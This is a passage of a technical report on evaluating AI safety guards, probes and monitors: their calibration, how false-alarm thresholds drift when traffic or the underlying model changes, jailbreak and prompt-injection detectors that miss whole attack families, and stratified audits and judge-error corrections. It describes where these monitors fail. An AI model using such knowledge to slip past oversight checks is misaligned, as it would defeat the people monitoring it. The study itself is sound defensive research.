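| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

Qwen3Guard also made more errors with a confidence above 90 per cent. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is fairly good, but its log score is more than twice as bad as that of always forecasting 50 per cent, so it probably made some errors with extreme confidence.

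Lek and colleagues had an interest in the result, and some of their choices may have favoured LLaDA-Guard. They ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, because that version performed best. This may have raised its probabilities on benign text. Unlike the AUPRC average, the averages for ECE, Brier score and log score also include a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Without that benchmark, the average ECEs are 0.122 for Qwen3Guard, 0.088 for WildGuard and 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard, so LLaDA-Guard still leads Qwen3Guard by 0.045 but leads WildGuard by only 0.011. LLaDA-Guard is also worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation data, with an ECE of 0.160 compared with 0.071.

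The comparison uses the guards' original probabilities. A service with labelled traffic could recalibrate Qwen3Guard, which might remove much of its disadvantage while keeping its better ranking. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities are therefore most valuable to a service without labelled traffic.

One cause of bad probabilities may be that guards respond to the prompt when they are supposed to classify the reply. When Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, Qwen3Guard's probability that the reply was unsafe rose by 0.39 on average. WildGuard's rose by 0.29 and LLaDA-Guard's by 0.10. Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect with blank replies, which Llama Guard 3 gave a 63 per cent chance of being safe after a safe prompt but only 16 per cent after an unsafe one.

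The two studies also give very different ECEs for the same guards on the same benchmarks:

| Guard and benchmark | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 0.198 | 0.080 |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 |

Differences in instructions, text length or the number of bands might explain this. Whatever the cause, ECEs measured by different researchers aren't a safe basis for choosing between guards.

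### Predicting when a guard is wrong

A company that uses someone else's guard may see only its decisions, and privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the messages. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) tried to estimate the chance that each decision is correct by training a second model on labelled public data. They used 13 datasets covering harmful content, jailbreaks and attempts to hijack AI systems with hidden instructions. In each round they held out one whole dataset to imitate traffic the second model had never seen.

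The best of these estimators was a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Its results for three guards were:

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Estimator's AUROC | Estimator's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.693 | 0.781 | 0.206 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.583 | 0.766 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.679 | 0.732 | 0.216 |

Here AUROC measures how well the estimates rank correct decisions above wrong ones. With the best estimator for each guard, the ranking was good enough that a company could accept 24 to 36 per cent of decisions without review while keeping the error rate among them at or below 10 per cent.

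The probabilities were too inaccurate to measure the guard's overall accuracy. Averaging them over a dataset estimates the guard's accuracy on that dataset, but with an ECE of about 0.2, the estimate could be wrong by about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend their method for ranking decisions and choosing which to review, but not for estimating accuracy.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asked it to judge whether the guards' decisions were correct. Its judgements of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions were right up to 83 per cent of the time. Because there are only two labels, reversing every decision it called wrong would produce a guard with the same 83 per cent accuracy, so GPT-5.4 was effectively acting as a better guard. But it gave only verdicts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated.

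### Evidence from outside moderation

Overconfidence isn't universal. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested several ways of estimating whether a model's answers were correct. A small trained component was underconfident, while the model's own stated confidence was too high. Platt scaling cut the trained component's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and gave it the best Brier score of all the methods, 0.09, compared with 0.13 for a language-model judge.

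Stated confidence can also be useless for finding errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined Apple's on-device model, whose stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 per cent. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.471, so lowering the stated numbers could improve calibration but wouldn't help anyone identify the wrong answers.

Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to give a probability with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. It reports a smoothed ECE of 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These results are encouraging, but each question had one correct answer, whereas moderation often involves cases about which reasonable people disagree.

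### Rare harm, disputed labels and small models

Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and benign items are too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter in real traffic. Hu's general models each saw about 700 benign items. Even if a model had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still have been about 0.4 per cent, which would mean around 4,000 false alarms in a million messages with 100 harmful ones. The probabilities produced by Hu's fitted temperatures are also calibrated for a population that is half harmful, so they would need correcting for the real base rate.

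Benchmark labels also limit how well calibration can be measured. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the original labels was high overall, at 0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the Aegis benchmark it fell to 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. These figures are rough because there were only 25 items per benchmark, but they suggest that some Aegis labels follow a different policy or are wrong. A guard that followed its own policy perfectly and was always certain would have an ECE of 0.08 on a benchmark whose labels differed from its answers on 8 per cent of items.

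Hu also left out items from the ToxiGen benchmark that human raters had placed in the middle of the toxicity scale. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the cases where a moderator should be uncertain and a good probability would be most useful.

Most of the moderators in these studies are open-weight models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, partly because researchers can't always get answer probabilities from closed models. Hu could calculate an ECE of 0.146 for GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's interface returns the probabilities of the model's answer letters, but the interface doesn't return them for GPT-5.4 mini. Researchers can still ask such a model to state a probability, as *ConfidenceBench* did, and check it against labelled moderation cases.

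## Does a validated threshold hold after the traffic or the model changes?

A validated threshold often doesn't hold after the traffic or the model changes. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of benign messages does so only for the model and the kind of messages the developer used to set it. If either changes, the false positive rate can rise or fall many times over while AUROC barely changes. Measuring calibration on a fixed benchmark can't reveal this, because the messages and the model stay the same throughout the test.

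For example, at a threshold of 0.6, the ten-message filter flags one of the six benign messages, C. Adding 0.2 to every score preserves the order, so AUROC is still 0.79, but E and F rise to 0.75 and 0.65, and the filter now flags three of the six benign messages. Subtracting 0.2 from the original scores instead leaves only A and B above the threshold, which eliminates false alarms but lowers the TPR from 3/4 to 2/4.

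When scores shift upward, the false positive rate (FPR) grows by the largest factor at strict thresholds. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve centred on 2.33. AUROC is 0.95, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of benign messages and half of the harmful ones. If every score rises by 1, the same threshold flags 9.2 per cent of benign messages and 84 per cent of harmful ones. At a threshold set for a 5 per cent FPR, the same shift raises the FPR to 26 per cent, a fivefold increase rather than a ninefold one.

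### Curated prompts and real users

Developers often set thresholds on tidy public datasets, whose prompts differ from what people type into a chatbot. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the effect on detectors of jailbreaks. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals and one simple check for improbable wording, each on four chat models. They set every threshold to flag 5 per cent of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, the dataset of ordinary instructions. Then they applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users:

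| Detector | Lowest FPR across the four models | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares a prompt with benign and malicious examples, layer by layer) | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect (reads hidden states) | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable wording | 12.2% | 17.4% |

A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target FPR somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9 per cent, but 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample isn't the main problem.

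The threshold is too low because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, the scores are lower partly because Dolly also supplied some of their benign examples. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, the FPR was above 5 per cent in 19 of the 20 combinations.

With the Dolly thresholds, the detectors also caught more jailbreaks than they would within the intended budget. Across twelve families of jailbreaks, the linear probe on Llama-2 caught an average of 95 per cent of prompts with its Dolly threshold, but 71 per cent with a threshold set on ToxicChat. On Vicuna, another chat model, the same change lowered the probe's average from 77 to 40 per cent.

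A threshold set on one source of real traffic can flag a different share of prompts from another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1 per cent of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another large collection of chatbot conversations. Thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of WildChat. With 10,000 prompts, chance would usually move a 1 per cent rate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, so the two populations differ. Less than half of the WildChat sample was in English, compared with 79 per cent of the LMSYS-Chat sample, but Karne doesn't test whether language explains the gap.

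New tasks can have the same effect on monitors for software agents. Gao used 100 benign cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools, to set a threshold with 95 per cent confidence that the FPR would be at most 10 per cent. On new tasks, a probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7 per cent), and a monitor that combined the probe with visible text did so in 20 per cent. If the new tasks had come from the same population as the old ones, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been below 0.2 per cent.

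Each of Gao's cases contains up to ten attempts at one task, and a false alarm on any attempt counts against the whole case. Gao set the threshold on whole cases, so the repeated attempts don't explain the failure. But a service that validated a threshold on single attempts and then let its agents retry would have a much higher false positive rate per task than it had measured. If the FPR is 5 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

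### A new model under an old probe

A probe reads a model's activations, so replacing the model changes its input even if users send exactly the same messages. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a service updates the model and leaves the probe and threshold alone. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold for an FPR of 1 per cent, and then ran the same prompts through the updated model. Their 18 main comparisons cover 16 updates to public models, two of them tested on two datasets. Here are six of the comparisons:

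| Update | FPR after, divided by FPR before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.40, 0.79 | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 0.71, 0.90 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.916, 0.916 |
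| OLMo 2 7B, last step of training | 1.06 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.74, 0.37 | 0.978, 0.973 |

(A base model has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the data.) AUROC fell by 0.0058 and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 comparisons.

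For a service with a million benign prompts a day, that update would increase false alarms from 10,100 to 151,200. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 315 eight-hour shifts a day instead of 21. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmful prompts a day. The probe would catch 791 of them instead of 396, but the share of alarms that are real would fall from about one in 27 to one in 192.

The false alarms would also be spread unevenly over users. Shire and Kim also tested XSTest's 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous. After the same Mistral update, a probe at one of the model's middle layers flagged 48 per cent of them, up from 5 per cent.

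A surge in false alarms is easier to notice than a rise in missed harmful prompts. The update in the last row of the table cut the FPR to about an eighteenth of its old value and halved the TPR, so the probe missed 63 per cent of harmful prompts instead of 26 per cent. A service would see far fewer alarms and might wrongly conclude that its traffic had become safer.

### How often does this happen?

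In the study's first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one.

All the updates in the first phase started from base models, and most turned a base model into an instruct model. The second phase mainly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim warn against concluding from this comparison that updates to instruct models are safer, because the phases differed in other ways. Models received bare prompts in the first phase, while instruct models in the second received them in their usual chat format. The phases also used different data, and only in the second were the updates chosen by a rule fixed before any results were known.

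The way a probe reads the prompt matters. The main tests averaged activations over the words of the prompt. In the second phase, Shire and Kim instead read them at the last position. The FPR then no longer doubled in either of the two comparisons where it had doubled before, and in one of them it more than halved. They also chose the layers again for this version, so the reading position may not be the only reason for the difference.

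A looser target reduces the relative change in FPR but does not protect against large increases. With thresholds set for 5 per cent, the FPR at least doubled or halved in 6 of the 18 comparisons, down from 11 at 1 per cent. The other five had only roughly doubled or tripled at the 1 per cent target, and they still rose by 56 to 83 per cent at the 5 per cent target. The largest rise shrank from 17-fold to 5-fold, much as in the bell-curve example, but a fivefold rise from 5 per cent means flagging about a quarter of benign prompts.

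Even brief fine-tuning can change the FPR substantially. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral for 25 steps on a dataset of general instructions and, separately, on one meant to make models safer. At the worst-affected layer, the FPR was 1.6 times its target after the general data and 21 times after the safety data. Training for longer didn't make this worse. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sizes are uncertain, but an old probe may no longer work after a developer fine-tunes the model to make it safer.

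All the models in the study are open-weight and have at most 9 billion parameters. But the problem also occurred when the probe was a small neural network instead of a linear one. Its FPR at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase comparisons.

### Shift and stretch

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their model replaces each benign prompt's old score x with

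new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. The first part shifts all the scores and the second stretches them. Suppose the benign scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold was 2.33. After an update, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.2. Any prompt whose old score was above (2.33 − 0.8)/1.2, or about 1.27, now reaches the threshold. On a bell curve, that is 10 per cent of benign prompts. The shift alone would have given 6.3 per cent.

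The function is strictly increasing, so AUROC does not change if harmful scores change in the same way. Training new probes on the updated models changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002, so the updates seem to have left the information that the probes need largely intact.

For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before they had any test scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model's estimate of the change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90.5 per cent of the time. This overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate had hardly moved in 41 of the 63. In the 22 where the rate did move, the estimate was that close 17 times, compared with 9 for a version of the model that used only the shift. The model also needs scores from after the update, so it can help explain a change in FPR but can't be used to forecast one.

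### Checking without new labels

A service can test its old threshold by running stored benign prompts through the updated model. Nobody has to label anything new. Shire and Kim compared four ways to decide whether the FPR has at least doubled or halved, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase:

| Check | Changed cases that it flags | Unchanged cases that it clears |
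|---|---|---|
| AUROC has dropped by 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated FPR has doubled or halved | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts over the threshold has doubled or halved | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule takes its criteria from Duan's earlier benchmark of whether probes still work after updates. None of the 18 main comparisons met those criteria, so a developer who relied on them would have kept every old threshold.

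The second check uses the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, before and after the update, to fit a bell curve to each set and estimate the share above the threshold. Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well and is easier to explain. Neither method is exact. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1 per cent target, only about ten prompts score above the threshold before the update, so a few prompts near it can decide the result. The last check catches the most changes but raises too many alarms, because scores can change without affecting the FPR much.

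To measure the TPR, the service has to keep a set of labelled harmful prompts and run them through the new model as well, because none of the three checks on benign prompts measures it.

### Resetting the threshold

If the FPR has changed, the service can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold. For a 1 per cent target and 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is the score that about ten of them reach. In all nine first-phase comparisons, resetting the threshold this way returned the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

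Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily return the TPR to its old value. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the old threshold caught 79 per cent of harmful prompts and the reset threshold caught 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent before the update. The apparent gain at the old threshold had come from flagging far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. In most of the other comparisons, the TPR after resetting was close to its old value or above it.

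The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. A service that had stored Dolly prompts could reset its threshold correctly for Dolly and still flag a fifth of its users' benign prompts. The service also needs to store the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't show how the new model would score them.

A service without suitable stored prompts might adjust its threshold to keep flagging the same share of all its traffic. This works only while the base rate is steady. If harmful prompts become more common, the threshold rises and the classifier catches a smaller share of them. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts in the traffic from 1 to 5 per cent, most of the prompts above the new threshold were harmful. On the Aegis benchmark, the FPR fell to less than a third of its target, and the TPR fell to between 21 and 23 per cent.

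Another repair fits a function that maps the new model's activations back to the old model's, so that developers can keep using the old probe. It preserved AUROC, but with the most direct version, the FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase comparisons. A developer who checked only AUROC would think the repair had worked.

### When the threshold isn't the problem

Resetting the threshold corrects one that is in the wrong place, but it can't help if too many harmful cases score below the highest-scoring benign ones. Any threshold that keeps false alarms rare will then miss those cases. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can reset the threshold on current benign traffic and measure the TPR again. If the TPR is still too low, and the threshold isn't stricter than the false-alarm budget requires, the developer needs a better detector or a larger budget.

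Tehabsim and colleagues found both kinds of failure. When they reset MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of 500 jailbreak prompts but caught only one of them. If the benign and jailbreak scores had followed bell curves of equal width, MTK would have caught about 55 per cent of the family at the same FPR. Instead, the family's scores were bunched above those of most benign prompts but below the threshold.

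On Llama-2, the AUROC for the same family was 0.942 and the TPR was 11 per cent. But a threshold that raised the FPR from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent would have caught every prompt in the family. In a test with 500 benign prompts, that is 11 more false alarms, so a slightly different sample of benign prompts could have led to a very different TPR.

Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had such a gap in at least one sizeable family, with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20 per cent at the 5 per cent target. At a 1 per cent target, no internal detector caught more than 42 per cent of jailbreaks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.96.

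Detectors of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads tries to override its instructions, show how separation itself can change with the traffic. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on prompts from three public datasets and tested them on several others. They read each TPR from the ROC curve of the test set in question, as if someone had already put the threshold in exactly the right place:

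| Detector | Test prompts | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | Same sources as training | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | New sources | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Word frequencies | Same sources as training | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Word frequencies | Benign prompts worded like attacks | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Word frequencies plus flags for suspicious phrases | Benign prompts worded like attacks | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

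RoBERTa's TPR at a 5 per cent FPR fell from 96 to 58 per cent on new sources, and no new threshold could restore it without raising the FPR above 5 per cent. The flags for suspicious phrases had slightly improved AUROC on the familiar sources, from 0.90 to 0.92, but they made the detector nearly useless once harmless prompts contained similar phrases.

The figures for the familiar sources are rough because that test set had only 40 benign prompts. A single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5 per cent, so the 1 per cent column allows none. The results from the first new test set are more reliable because it had 384 benign prompts. On that set, a hybrid detector with an AUROC of 0.78 caught nothing at a 1 per cent FPR, while the word-frequency detector, with an AUROC of only 0.67, caught 11 per cent.

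Gao's results show that a low TPR can have both causes at once. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, a monitor that combined text and activations had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64 per cent of high-stakes cases at a threshold certified for a 5 per cent FPR. Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting the threshold, and had to use the highest score among them to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit. The FPR on test data was 0.7 per cent, well below the limit. More benign cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR.

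In another of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. With 372 benign cases, the certified threshold caught 72 per cent of refusals, while an ordinary 5 per cent threshold with no safety margin caught 75 per cent. Almost all of the misses therefore remained without the margin, which suggests that the probe's scores didn't separate those cases well enough.

Training can sometimes directly improve the ranking at low FPRs. Gao tried an objective that counted only the ROC curve below 10 per cent FPR. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold certified for 10 per cent, the TPR rose from 78 to 81 per cent and the FPR fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the more useful monitor. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a separate version designed for a 5 per cent FPR lowered the TPR from 72 to 57 per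 cent.

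## How should an evaluation be designed when the decision depends on absolute risk?

When a decision depends on absolute risk, the developer should first choose the number that will determine the decision and define the cases it describes. The developer then keeps separate data for fitting and testing, draws a sample, measures the number and compares it with a limit set in advance. The developer tests again after a change to the system or its traffic. Sampling is usually the hardest step, because a sample of ordinary size may contain no examples of a rare harm.

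### The decision and the population

Suppose a chatbot writes a million outputs a week, and a filter blocks the 1,000 with the highest scores. The company will keep the service open only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the outputs that reach users are harmful. It therefore needs to estimate the rate of harm among unblocked outputs. It doesn't need a calibrated probability for each output, though it would if it wanted to set the blocking threshold based on how bad each kind of error is.

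The company also has to specify which users, languages and weeks the limit covers, and whether it applies to single outputs or whole conversations. If each output independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, about 2 per cent of conversations with 20 outputs will contain at least one harmful output.

A rate measured on one population may be a poor estimate of the rate in another. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models write extremely long or repetitive replies. They generated prompts at random from the vocabulary of a separate language model, so that every model was tested on the same, precisely defined population. The estimated probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They therefore treat their results as reference measures for comparing models, not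 as estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

Past conversations are a better source for estimating rates in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests cover too little and don't represent real use, and that models can recognise them as tests. They instead have the new model reply in realistic conversations, a method OpenAI also describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and used to test GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted error trends correctly 92 per cent of the time for GPT-5 models. Correct trends help identify a model that is getting worse, but they don't show that the predicted rates are correct.

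### Data for fitting and data for testing

The developer needs three separate sets of labelled cases. The developer trains the classifier on the first and uses the second, drawn from the population in question, to recalibrate the scores and set the threshold. The second set can serve both purposes because a strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change which messages are flagged under a given false-alarm budget. The third set is for the final test, so it can't be used for training, recalibration or setting the threshold.

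Reusing the test set makes it easier for a filter to pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests ten filters whose true risk is exactly at the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes.

A random split isn't always enough to keep the sets separate. Messages from one user, or variants of one jailbreak, should all go into the same set, because a classifier trained on one variant may classify the others more easily. It also helps to test on later data. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, was developed on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and Van Calster and colleagues analyse a test of it on 894 patients recruited between 2015 and 2019. Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing on people from a different place, time or setting.

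### A stratified audit

The company can't label a million outputs, and a random sample would waste most of its effort. If 1,580 of the million were harmful, a random 1,600 would contain two or three harmful outputs on average, and about 8 per cent of such samples would contain none. A stratified audit instead divides the outputs into groups by score and takes a random sample from each:

| Score | Outputs | Checked | Harmful among those checked | Weight | Estimated harmful |
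|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Middle | 49,000 | 400 | 8 | 122.5 | 980 |
| Low | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

Each reviewed output is given a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Reviewers check one in five high-scoring outputs, so each one they check counts as five. Adding up the weights of the harmful outputs gives an estimate of 1,580 harmful outputs, or 0.16 per cent of all outputs. The reviewers find 128 harmful outputs among the 1,600 they check, so without weights they would report a rate of 8 per cent, about 50 times too high.

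The weights give the right total on average, even if the filter's poor scores make the estimate less precise. An output with weight w has a 1/w chance of selection. If it is harmful, it adds w to the estimate when reviewers select it and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The method requires every output to have a known chance of selection above zero, so a company that never checks low-scoring outputs can't use it.

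The estimate of 1,580 is very uncertain. In the middle group, 8 harmful outputs among 400 are compatible with a rate between 0.9 and 3.9 per cent, or 430 to 1,900 harmful outputs. The low group adds even more uncertainty. None of the 1,000 outputs checked there was harmful, but the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. The group could therefore contain about 2,850 harmful outputs, more than the whole estimate.

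The standard formula for a 95 per cent interval omits this uncertainty. It estimates the variation within each group from the labels, and all 1,000 low-scoring labels are the same, so it treats the estimate of zero for that group as exact. The resulting interval for the total is about 900 to 2,250.

The low group also affects the estimate of the filter's TPR. Blocking the high group catches an estimated 600 of 1,580 harmful outputs, a TPR of 38 per cent. If the low group contained 2,850 more harmful outputs, the TPR would be 14 per cent.

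The estimate of the total is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's rate of harm. If the low group's rate is 1 in 10,000, the best split of 1,600 checks is about 50 in the high group, 650 in the middle and 900 in the low. The company's 200 checks in the high group are more useful for measuring the filter's precision than for estimating the total.

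### The rule of three

The figure of 2,850 comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that n random outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check 1,000 outputs and find none harmful, this shows only that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs with none harmful. If the test allows one harmful output, the sample has to be about 47,000, and if it allows two, about 63,000. The developer must fix the sample size and the number of harmful outputs allowed before starting, because checking more outputs until the result passes gives a bad system extra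 chances.

A system whose true rate of harmful outputs is below the limit can still fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 outputs contains 1.5 harmful ones on average and has only a 22 per cent chance of containing none. Even at 1 in 100,000, that chance is 74 per cent. A developer who expects the true rate to be close to the limit should plan a larger sample and allow some harmful outputs in it.

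The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they miss one in ten, the developer needs about 33,000 clean labels instead of 30,000.

### Correcting an imperfect judge

Expert reviewers are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Suppose a judge labels 3 per cent of outputs harmful. Its sensitivity, which is its TPR, is 0.90, and its specificity, the share of benign outputs it labels benign, is 0.98. Its FPR is therefore 0.02. If θ is the true rate of harm, the judge flags a share

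observed rate = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With these numbers, θ = (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1 per cent. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 114 are harmful and the judge flags 102 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,886 benign ones, so about two thirds of its 300 flags are wrong.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the uncorrected rate overstates harm when the true rate is below a certain point and understates it above that point. For the judge above, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 17 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must be better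 than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR.

When harm is rare, the correction depends mostly on the judge's specificity. Raising the specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 would raise the corrected rate from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent, and lowering it to 0.97 would reduce the corrected rate to zero. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the corrected rate only from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent.

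Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that includes the human-labelled cases used to measure the judge's errors. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here r is the observed rate among n judged outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful outputs that people have labelled. Suppose the judge reads 100,000 outputs and people label 500 benign and 100 harmful ones. The margin of error is 1.4 percentage points either way, so the company can't rule out a rate of zero. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 benign labels, and reducing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 4,100.

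This judge is almost useless on its own for checking the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, using the judge to estimate it with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points requires about 630,000 benign labels, while having people label outputs directly would take about 25,000. Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone, but these don't include rare harm combined with a 2 per cent FPR.

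*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a more common outcome. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made similar points, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs that also had human labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and redrawing the judge's error rates. For a rare harm, 164 labels would be far too few, because three errors among 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false positive rate from 0.7 to 9 per cent.

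### Borrowed error rates

Developers may want to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of harmful and benign outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rate within each class stays the same. A new model that writes in a different style can change those error rates.

Suppose a new model has the same true rate of harm as the old one, 1.1 per cent, but its benign outputs contain more warnings, which raise the judge's FPR from 2 to 4 per cent. The judge flags 5.0 per cent of the new model's outputs. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated harm rate of 3.4 per cent, so the new model appears three times as harmful as the old one.

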